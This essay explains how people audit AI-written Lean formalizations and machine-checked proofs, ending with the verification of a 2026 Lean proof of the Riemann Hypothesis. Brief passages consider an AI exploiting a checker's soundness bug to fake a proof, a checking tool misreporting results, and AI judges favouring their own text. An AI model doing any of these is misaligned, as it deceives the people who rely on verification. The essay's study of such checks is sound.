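A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition behind it that doesn't come from a trusted library. For OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem, this took a committee of five physicists about two weeks. That is still far less work than understanding a 1,147-page proof, so Miranda's comparison holds, but the statement is not always as short as he describes.

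Prove2Me, a website where AI agents contribute Lean proofs to shared projects, limits how much people have to read. Before a project starts, a person must confirm the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the milestone lemmas that structure the proof (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The agents can then add any number of intermediate lemmas without a human audit. A badly stated lemma may be useless, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof of the main theorem.

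### Comparing the Lean code with its source

The most direct form of statement audit is for an expert to read the Lean statement next to the original text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, did this for their system M2F, which turned 479 pages of textbooks and papers into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. M2F links each Lean declaration to the passage it came from, so the auditor doesn't have to search for it. For each theorem, the auditor checks:

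1. whether "for all" and "there exists" appear in the right order, including any "for all" that the prose leaves implicit;
2. whether the side conditions are present, such as that a set is not empty;
3. whether the conclusion is as strong as the original;
4. whether the Lean version has added or dropped an assumption.

All 875 theorems in the evaluation passed without needing an edit. Wang and colleagues used AI reviewers only for triage, because an AI system had written the statements and an AI reviewer might share its blind spots.

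The auditors found no mistakes in 875 statements. If they would have noticed every mistake, the true error rate is below about 0.35% at 95% confidence, but there is no evidence of how many they would have noticed. Wang and colleagues could have measured this by hiding known errors among the statements. They also kept no record for individual statements, so nobody can look up how the auditors judged a difficult case. The protocol covers only theorems and lemmas, with no separate step for definitions.

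Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with what appears to be the same real-analysis textbook, by Jiří Lebl. Their AI judges accepted only about 59% of the real-analysis statements that compiled. Both results could be right, because the translating system was different and the judges wrongly reject some faithful statements. But the gap is large enough to justify a second audit of M2F.

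An auditor should also check that the code contains the claimed theorem at all. In February 2026, according to the archive of the Lean users' forum, David Loeffler, who helped add the zeta function to Mathlib, looked at a collection of Lean code offered to the library. Its author claimed to have formalized the Jacobi transformation law, but Loeffler found that the file only defined a proposition with that name and did not prove it. Such a file compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms, because defining a proposition in Lean does not require proving it.

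### Translating the statement back into words

Many mathematicians can't read Lean fluently, and back-translation lets them take part in an audit. It works in three steps:

1. An AI model receives the formal statement and its definitions, but not the original text.
2. The model writes in ordinary language what the formal statement claims.
3. A person or another model compares this description with the original.

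The first model has to work without the original, or it might repeat the original and overlook what the Lean code means.

On Prove2Me, a person makes the comparison. In one example, from a project on an Erdős problem, the back-translation makes explicit that two sets in the statement don't have to be related to each other, and that the statement also covers n = 0. Someone who already knows the problem could easily miss either detail. The person then has to click on each statement to confirm it, but the click doesn't show how carefully they read it.

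In the tool claimcheck, a second AI model makes the comparison. Amster, Baker and colleagues tested the tool in *claimcheck* (2026) on mathematical theorems and on software requirements written in Dafny, a language in which a programmer attaches a contract to each piece of code and a verifier checks that the code meets it. One requirement was to remove the front element of an array `a`. The contract required the result to equal the slice `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which contains every element except the last. The verifier therefore approves a program that removes the last element instead of the first. The first model described the result as all the elements except the last one, and the second model identified the conflict with the word "front" in the requirement.

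Amster and colleagues compared claimcheck with a single model that sees both the requirement and the formal version. Both methods had the same hints about harmless rewording and common mistakes. The Dafny test had 182 unfaithful contracts, all of which pass the verifier, and 180 faithful ones.

| | Unfaithful versions caught | Faithful versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 92.3% | 85.6% |
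| Dafny, claimcheck | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Lean, single model | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88.4% | 87.4% |

For software requirements, claimcheck did better on both measures. It missed about 10 of the unfaithful contracts, compared with about 14 for the single model. For Lean, it accepted many more faithful statements but missed nearly three times as many unfaithful ones. If 43% of the statements under review are faithful, as Bourigault and colleagues estimated for theirs, a Lean statement that claimcheck passes has an 85% chance of being faithful, compared with 93% for one that the single model passes. The single model is therefore the better choice for Lean if the main aim is to avoid relying on a wrong theorem.

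Hiding the requirement from the first model helped. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful versions. But the benefit of back-translation shrinks as judges improve. In a variant where the judge also sees the formal version, the strongest judge they tried scored within a point of its score when working alone with the hints.

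The unfaithful versions in this test are also somewhat artificial. All were short, and most were made by mechanically editing correct ones, such as by negating a theorem or changing a number. Amster and colleagues report that the direct judge did better in an earlier comparison, on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.85, against 0.65 for back-translation.

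Back-translation also has to be faithful, as Eigner and colleagues point out, so a match with the original statement only suggests that the Lean statement is correct. For example, a model might recognize a famous theorem from the Lean code and write down the textbook version, including a condition that the code leaves out.

### What a second AI judge adds

Another method is to accept a statement only if several AI models approve it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 227 statements from university textbooks. Each Lean version first had to compile. Then two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each compared it with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. It passed if both gave it at least 9.

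People then checked samples of what had passed. One expert confirmed 67 of 70 statements written by Zhang and colleagues' own AI agent. Three reviewers, deciding by majority vote, confirmed 44 of 46 written by Harmonic's Aristotle. Together they confirmed 111 of 116, or 96%, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 90% to 98%.

This figure depends on how good the statements were before the judges filtered them. The agent produced 198 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 67, of which people found 13 faithful. If 96% of the other 131 are faithful, then about 70% of all the agent's compiling statements were faithful, and the judges' filtering raised that share to 96%. The judges would then have passed roughly nine in ten of the faithful statements and one in ten of the unfaithful ones. For Aristotle, filtering raised the share only from 89% to 96%.

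The same judges' approvals would be less reliable if fewer of the statements were faithful. If 430 of 1,000 statements were faithful, a judge that passes 90% of the faithful ones and 10% of the others would pass 387 faithful statements and 57 unfaithful ones, so about 13% of the statements it passed would be unfaithful.

| | Faithful statements passed | Unfaithful statements passed | Share of passes that are faithful |
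|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 430 | 570 | 43% |
| One judge | 387 | 57 | 87% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 348 | 6 | 98% |
| Two judges with the same errors | 387 | 57 | 87% |

A second judge whose errors are independent of the first's removes most of the unfaithful statements that the first let through, but also rejects another 39 faithful ones. If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, it catches none of them, however often the two agree. Real judges, like proof checkers, share some errors but not all.

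GPT-5.2 and Gemini were close to the bottom row of the table. Of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested, Gemini rejected only 17. A second judge with the error rates above would have rejected more than 130 if its errors were independent. Gemini rejected so few partly because it was more lenient than GPT-5.2, and a lenient second judge rarely changes the outcome even if its errors are independent. The result of 111 out of 116 is therefore mostly evidence about GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that the judges' agreement is not independent confirmation, citing evidence that different language models tend to make the same errors.

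In 2026 researchers used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations against the books. Eigner and colleagues, citing Bastounis and colleagues, report that the translations contained many incorrectly formalized statements.

Models may also judge their own work too kindly. Amster and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, which found that language models recognize and favour text they wrote themselves. So it makes sense for the judge and the system that wrote the statement to come from different companies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 showed no sign of favouring newer models from its own company. It accepted 83.3% of the statements from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the same share from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-5.2 wrote neither set, so this doesn't test whether it favours its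 own output.

As the systems that write statements improve, a judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%, because the judge rejects far more faithful statements than unfaithful ones.

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the statements that Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote and that compiled, but two newer models reviewed the rejections and found real translation errors in only four. Most of the rejections were probably false alarms, although Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and so partly judged its own work, and on earlier statements this method missed about one in six of the errors people had found. People who have to follow up many false alarms for each real error may stop looking carefully.

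### Testing a definition by its consequences

A reader can also check a definition by proving things that ought to follow from it. Here is a plausible attempt to define prime numbers as those with no divisors except 1 and themselves:

```
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

example : MyPrime 1 := by
  intro d hd
  left
  exact Nat.dvd_one.mp hd
```

An auditor might expect to prove that 2 is prime, that 4 is not and that 1 is not. The first two proofs work, but the third fails, and the code above proves that 1 is prime. The definition omits the requirement that n be greater than 1. With this definition, numbers no longer have a unique factorization into primes, since 6 is both 2 · 3 and 1 · 2 · 3. The auditor can catch the error just by knowing that 1 isn't prime, without spotting the missing condition in the definition.

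These tests are formal statements too, so people still have to read them and decide which ones are enough. But they are usually simpler than the definition, and a mistake in the definition goes unnoticed only if the tests allow it. The best tests allow only one possibility, like the two theorems in Mathlib that together determine the zeta function. The standard axioms for quantum fields are a weaker test, since a free field also satisfies them.

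As a related test, Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one hypothesis or number at a time and running the proof again. If the proof still works although the change ought to matter, something is wrong. This would have exposed the theorem about the competition answer 129, whose proof also works for 130. But sometimes a proof works without a hypothesis because the original theorem assumed more than it needed, so someone has to decide which explanation applies.

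Once a person has confirmed one version of a statement, Lean can help to check others. Zhang and colleagues took 40 statements that their expert had confirmed and compared them with 183 other versions that the AI judges had accepted. For each pair, a program tried to derive each statement from the other. Each derivation had to use the statement it started from, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent, even if they are unrelated. The program succeeded for 113 of the 183 versions. The other 70 remain undecided, since a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ.

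Trying to prove a theorem can also expose an error in its statement. Wang and colleagues ran M2F on FATE-H, a benchmark of 100 algebra problems stated in Lean, and it failed on four. They then found that one of the four had a faulty formal statement that was impossible to prove. GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had missed the error when asked to compare the statement's meaning with the original problem. But a failed proof can reveal only mistakes that make a statement harder to prove.

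### What people and AI reviewers miss

Both people and AI got one of Zhang and colleagues' examples wrong. The textbook says that a non-empty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Only some matrices have an inverse, and the textbook assumes that those in the set do. Mathlib, however, defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix when there is no ordinary inverse. The set that contains only the zero matrix is then closed under products and inverses but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

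The three human reviewers graded this statement 10, 5 and 2. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. To catch the error, a reviewer had to know or look up Mathlib's convention, and neither people nor AI models did so reliably.

On the statements that the judges had rejected, any two human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. The human reviewers also missed errors that AI reviewers with access to Lean found later. For example, a majority of them called one Lean statement faithful even though it had dropped the condition a ≤ b, which made it false. The AI reviewers, in their final verdict, missed 10 of the 57 errors that the human majority had identified.

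AI judges also tend to reject faithful statements because of unusual wording. Gemini gave 5 out of 10 to a statement about contractible spaces (spaces that can be continuously shrunk to a point), although every human reviewer who graded the statement accepted it.

An AI reviewer's objections can be easier to trust than its approvals. If it claims that the matrix statement is false, it can offer the set containing only the zero matrix as a counterexample, which a person or Lean can check. It can also explain why it considers a statement faithful, but those reasons don't give people anything comparable to check. This is a good reason to let AI reviewers search for mistakes and to have people approve the statements that matter most.

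### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

Objections from human reviewers need checking too. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with written proofs and Lean versions. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports that together cover all ten results. No error they report in a main result has been confirmed and survived scrutiny.

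An early review of the sixth result objected to a formula about probabilities, but the reviewers withdrew the objection because it applied only to an altered copy of the formula. In the paper, a bar over one symbol makes it mean the probability of failing. The bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF, so the formula seemed to describe the probability of succeeding.

The audit did not reconstruct all ten proofs. Three results had only one report each. One reviewer of the eighth result asked for a major revision because some steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki also organized the project and wrote some of the material they assessed, so the audit is not independent.

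The audit distinguishes the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. It says that people have to check whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Some of the reports look at this, but the audit mostly describes reviews of the written arguments and doesn't give a verdict on the match for each result. Verdicts on all ten Lean statements would have added more, because Lean can't check whether they match the paper.

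Later research provides some evidence for the paper's theorems. For example, the mathematician Song has published a stronger version of the seventh result. If Song's proof is valid and the definitions match, OpenAI's weaker result follows from it. This supports the paper's claim, but doesn't show that the Lean code states that claim correctly.

### Palomar and Tau Ceti

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) and the research institute ICARM have started Palomar, a new public registry of mathematics verified in Lean. It is meant to help people who aren't experts in Lean find out whether a collection of code proves what its authors claim, including whether the formal statements match the informal ones. Lean Pool, a similar new project, also maintains the code it accepts and offers tools to search it, whereas Palomar is only a registry.

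Tau Ceti is an AI-written library that builds on Mathlib and, according to the Lean FRO, follows a human-owned roadmap. AI systems also review the contributions, according to the project's code pages, using criteria that people write. People therefore decide what the library should contain and what counts as acceptable, and AI applies those decisions to each piece of code. Chen and colleagues note that Tau Ceti excludes recent research results and requires each roadmap to connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti.

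AI systems both write and review Tau Ceti's code, so the reviewers may miss the errors that the writers make. The project's description emphasizes that others should be able to reuse its material. This offers some protection, because a seriously wrong definition will often cause problems when someone tries to prove a standard theorem with it. A theorem that is weaker than intended may go unnoticed for much longer, especially if nobody needs the missing part. The project also keeps a permanent archive of its AI reviews, so anyone who finds a faulty statement can look up which reviewers passed it and whether those reviewers tend to miss the same things.

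## Trusting a proof too long for anyone to read

In a statement audit, people establish what a theorem claims and leave the proof to the machine. No one will read all of a proof that has millions of lines. For nearly fifty years, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a proof nobody can read isn't a proof in the usual sense, or at least deserves much less belief.

### Surveyability

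The argument over whether to trust such proofs began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then worked for more than 1,000 hours to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample, and nobody could repeat that work by hand.

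In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and understand it. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so belief in the theorem rests partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko didn't reject the theorem, but he concluded that people who accept it have changed what they mean by "proof".

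Tymoczko compared the 1976 computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so talented that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification, even for results whose proofs they can't follow. He thought relying on the computer differed from relying on Simon only in the evidence that each is reliable. A modern AI system resembles Simon much more than the 1976 computer did, because it has solved hard problems before and people often can't follow how it solves new ones. But if Claude supplies a Lean proof, mathematicians can check it with a program of their own choosing instead of taking Claude's word for the theorem.

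Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. This seems right. Whether a billion-step derivation follows the rules at every step doesn't depend on how carefully a referee reads it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that ordinary mathematics also depends on calculations that people trust from experience. Tymoczko was right that trusting a computer involves a belief about a physical machine, but this doesn't separate long proofs from short ones, because a person reading page 40 also has to trust their memory of page 1.

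The program used in the 1976 proof of the four color theorem was written only for that proof, so few people had a reason to examine it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq (now Rocq), including the correctness of the calculations. Anyone who believes the theorem because of Gonthier's proof relies on Coq's kernel, which also checks other Coq users' proofs.

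### Belief through a community's reading

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through other people's work with it, rather than through a chain of deductions, because that work tends to bring errors to light. Others read the proof, explain it to each other, use the theorem, generalize it and find new proofs. Proofs that a computer program is correct never get this treatment, since they are long and dull and hardly anyone wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who returns after several hours to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and thought this would give the programmer little reason for confidence.

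"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" gives an example of readers failing to find an error in a proof. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though both had every reason to look for one. A third group then obtained another proof of the American result, which shifted opinion, but the error still wasn't located. If both groups had written their proofs in Lean, using the same definitions, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them and identified the step that failed.

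When a machine checks a proof, people still read the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The kernel gets the kind of repeated use that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered a good source of confidence. Their objection still partly applies to a proof that one person checks once and nobody uses again. A long machine-checked proof is easier to believe if other people rerun it, shorten it and build on it.

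### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is an earlier case in which mathematicians couldn't finish checking a very long proof. Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof with about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify all the computer calculations.

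Hales then organized a project to write the whole proof in HOL Light and Isabelle. The machine check was finished in 2014 and covered the part that the referees had given up on. Hales and 21 co-authors published the result as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). Some of them had published errata for the original proof in the meantime, but none of the errors was fatal.

The proof's length also made it hard to check by machine. The proof depends on hundreds of inequalities, and checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours on many computers at once. No single run of HOL Light produced the complete theorem. The final formal theorem is that the Kepler conjecture follows from two assumptions: the inequalities, which the team had proved in separate runs, and a classification of certain graphs, which they had proved in Isabelle. People had to confirm that these pieces fitted together.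 This is a weakness in premise 3, that the checker examined the proof the author submitted with no extra assumptions, and a shorter proof wouldn't have had it.

Hales and Peter Scholze both understood their arguments and wanted to be certain of them. In December 2020, Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem that he thought might be his most important, writing, "Better be sure it's correct…" (Quanta Magazine, 2021). By contrast, a machine checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone fully understood the argument.

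### How errors add up

Suppose each page of a proof read by people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal error that nobody noticed, independently of the other pages. A 1,000-page proof is then sound with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. If another careful reader catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the probability rises to about 0.90, but for a 10,000-page proof checked the same way, it is only about 0.37.

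This model is too pessimistic in one respect, because mathematicians who understand an argument can often repair it. The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Its organizers declared it complete in the early 1980s, but it had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with another 1,200 pages. But repairs are slow and can go wrong too. The Simons Foundation describes mathematicians who find a tiny error, rebuild the theorem, and then find more errors.

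In a kernel-checked proof, the kernel examines every line in the same way, so a false step survives only if the checker has a soundness bug that lets it through. Let q be the chance that the checker has such a bug. If it does, let r be the chance that any one declaration (a single definition or theorem) triggers the bug by accident and gets a false step accepted. For a proof with n declarations, the chance of a wrong acceptance is then

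q × (1 − (1 − r)^n).

If q is 1 in 100 and r is 1 in a million (both invented numbers), a proof with 1,000 declarations has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly accepted. For the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which has about 1.47 million declarations, the chance would be 1 in 130. The risk therefore grows with length, but it can never exceed q, whereas in the page-by-page model it approaches certainty. Adding a good second checker lowers q.

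This formula assumes that the author isn't looking for bugs. An author who is looking for them doesn't need a long proof, as Trail of Bits showed with a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. An AI system might also exploit a soundness bug to avoid the real work, but Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* because he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try it without being asked. That is mildly reassuring, though a successful exploit in a very long proof might go unnoticed.

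A proof's length affects the five premises to different degrees. It doesn't affect premise 4, the faithfulness of the statement, if the statement uses none of the proof's own definitions. It hardly affects premise 2, because the rules and axioms stay the same. It affects premise 3 more, because nobody can search 175,187 files by hand for code that interferes with the check.

The main danger to premise 1 is indirect. A checker that runs out of time or memory should give no verdict, which is harmless, but developers add shortcuts to their kernels to avoid this. One of August's soundness bugs came from one such shortcut, the stored equalities.

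### What Alpöge released

Alpöge published the proof with a four-page note on 20 November 2026. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. This is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one of the files contains comments, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Besides the Riemann Hypothesis, the code proves one version of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, ….

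Alpöge writes in the note that serious work began on 6 October and the decisive step came on 15 November. He guided the early work, but Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Mint quotes him as writing that he published the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* lists higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, among the subjects he hasn't mastered.

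The note also gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated the number. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge said on 23 November that the number was a joke and apologized. It is therefore not a reliable measure of the proof's length. The size of the Lean code is documented, but it doesn't show how long the argument has to be either, because Alpöge acknowledges that much of the code is unnecessary.

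At first, there was good reason to doubt the proof. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Nearly all of those claims were papers that experts had to read to find the mistake, but anyone with a large enough computer could test this one the same day.

### What the checks covered

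Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks within hours. By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had the following results:

| What he checked | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source compiles | Lean 4.33.1 | All 175,187 files, no errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | `#print axioms` | Only the three standard ones |
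| The copy of Mathlib is the official one | File comparison | All 8,322 files identical |
| Compiled proofs, file by file | Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Compiled proofs, file by file | lean4lean | All accepted, five of them on a second try |
| The full export | nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| The full export | con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| The full export | Lean's kernel | Still running |
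| The five statements match the challenge | con-leche's comparison mode | All five match |
| The whole procedure | Comparator | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The comparison of the Mathlib files matters because if Alpöge had supplied his own altered copy, the name `RiemannHypothesis` could have stood for something else, as the plus sign did in Rute's 1 + 0 = 0. The challenge file gives further protection because it states the five theorems using only Mathlib. Sutherland's copy of that file also had the same digital fingerprint as one that another community member had generated separately.

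Several checkers ran into limits. lean4lean failed at first on the five files because they contain long computations that exceeded its default number of steps. It accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, though a newer version of con-leche supported it. None of these programs rejected the proof. In such a log, "declined" means that the checker has not found an error in the proof but also provides no evidence that it is correct.

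The official kernel was still running because the export is 61.6 gigabytes and this kernel uses only one processor thread. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads. If it kept all of them busy, a single thread would need about 37 hours, and nothing suggests that the official kernel would be faster. Sutherland estimates that repeating the checks takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, which many universities have but most people don't.

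He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool that uses models from the same family as the one that found the proof. The tool could have misreported the results, but he published the files, their fingerprints and the exact commands, so other people can rerun the checks instead of relying on his report.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

The next day, 21 November, the two communities issued a joint statement, Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It certifies that both the formal statement and the proof are correct, and gives four reasons:

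1. Mathlib already contained the formal statement, and experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully examined it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and their exports were identical.
3. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's.
4. Several checkers had accepted the export, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and programs that third parties had written in other languages.

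Identical exports from dozens of machines are good evidence for premise 3. If a hostile program hidden in the code had tampered with the export on Sutherland's computer, it would have had to make exactly the same changes on all the other machines. The checkers then read only the export, which does not run any code.

The statement is also relevant to premise 2, the consistency of Lean's rules. According to the statement, there is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that con-leche and con-ron can't accept a false proof. Someone who trusts that proof can rely on set theory and doesn't have to trust Lean's logic separately, but they still have to trust whatever checked the proof about con-leche.

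The statement and Sutherland's log don't quite agree. The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But *Гипотеза Римана* reported that Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export was still going as of 22 November, and menow.fr also found some full checks unfinished in the log that afternoon. Someone else's run may have finished sooner, or the communities may have counted the kernel's check of the compiled files. Even without the kernel's check of the export, the case was strong, because the kernel had accepted every file in compiled form and two other programs had accepted the export. A wrong proof would have had to tamper with the official kernel or exploit a bug in it, and also get past both of the other programs, including lean4lean.

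At least four checkers accepted this proof. Acceptance by only two would not have been conclusive, as Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. One of the checkers, con-leche, was so new that an author working in October would have had little time to find its weaknesses.

### Shortening the proof

People outside Anthropic first tried to shorten the code by removing whatever the final theorems don't use. IT之家 reports that this would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The same project found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest is mathematical theory that the argument needs, much of it new to Lean.

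On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions of the proof, also written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Sernau's method replaced defined terms with their definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, then simplified that argument and divided it up again. This made it possible to remove detours that ran across many files. Some parts also got entirely new arguments.

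The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the short version in one to two hours. Lean's kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the short version, and Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Sutherland also got favourable results from their own checks. Because the short version has the same five main theorems, it no longer matters much whether the official kernel finished checking the 61.6-gigabyte export.

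The short version is also evidence against a hidden exploit. If a proof depends on a soundness bug, someone who removes everything unnecessary is left with the bug, as Gopinathan was with the false Collatz proof. The Riemann proof shrank by more than 99% and still had tens of thousands of lines of number theory. This isn't conclusive, because the same company's model wrote both versions and Sernau was trying to simplify the mathematics, not to find exploits. A short version from someone else would be better evidence. IT之家 quotes a commenter who claimed to be about 70% done with one, using an OpenAI model.

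Other people have also begun to build on the result, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered such use part of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to another family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension's Lean code uses three extra axioms, each meant to state a theorem from the literature. Until somebody confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the extension has a weaker basis than the original, although both compile and came from the same method.

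### Knowing that it holds and understanding why

By early December there was very little reason to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis, but hardly anyone could explain why it is true, and mathematicians' complaints about the proof were mostly about this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge, who released the proof, should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao said that people had learned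 "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof and compared the method to strip-mining.

James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was more hopeful. He told *Nature* that the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people properly understand it. That condition makes the proof's value depend on work that remained to be done. He and the critics seem to disagree more about how likely this proof is to yield something worth understanding than about what mathematics is for.

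In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston measured success in mathematics by whether it helps people understand and think more clearly, not by the number of theorems. He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour theorem mostly because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted it was true. On this reading, Tymoczko was right to value surveyability, because people need it to learn from a proof, but wrong to make it a condition for being a proof.

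Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the guarantee that it never errs depended on the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is enough to remove that assumption, and nobody needs to understand their proof to rely on the test. Mathematicians have proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis. Those that need it for wider families of functions are still conditional, and people who want to extend the proof to those families themselves would benefit from understanding it.

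Understanding had already begun to improve. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into 14 components and three stages:

1. The proof bounds certain sums over prime numbers from above. The bound is barely larger than √x, and it holds at every point x of a long interval. Such intervals exist arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would force these sums above the bound somewhere in one of the intervals. So there is no such zero.
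3. The remaining zeros in question are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, which the previous stage has ruled out. So they all lie on the line.

The last two stages use methods that specialists know well, and the kernel has checked them separately, with the bound as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the bound. One idea behind it is that a nonzero number can't be both very divisible and very small. A nonzero multiple of 1,000, for example, is at least 1,000 in size. The proof constructs highly divisible objects and limits how large they can be. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge traces this strategy in the note to Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. To get enough divisibility, Claude suggested a chain of about √x theta lifts, each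 of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Longer accounts are under way. Rubinstein has explained the main argument in 15 steps, and the 22 November version of his text has 265 pages but leaves several intermediate results unproved. Bartosz Naskręcki has written 1,155 pages, and another project has produced 1,687. According to Root.cz, AI wrote much of this text, and no person had independently reviewed all of it by about the start of December.

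The page-by-page model of error applies to these texts too. If each page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake, the 1,155-page version would have a 31% chance of containing none. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a mistake in the prose wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, but a reader could learn an argument that doesn't work. A reader who doubts a step can at least settle the matter by finding the corresponding lemma in the Lean version, which readers of an ordinary 1,155-page paper can't do.

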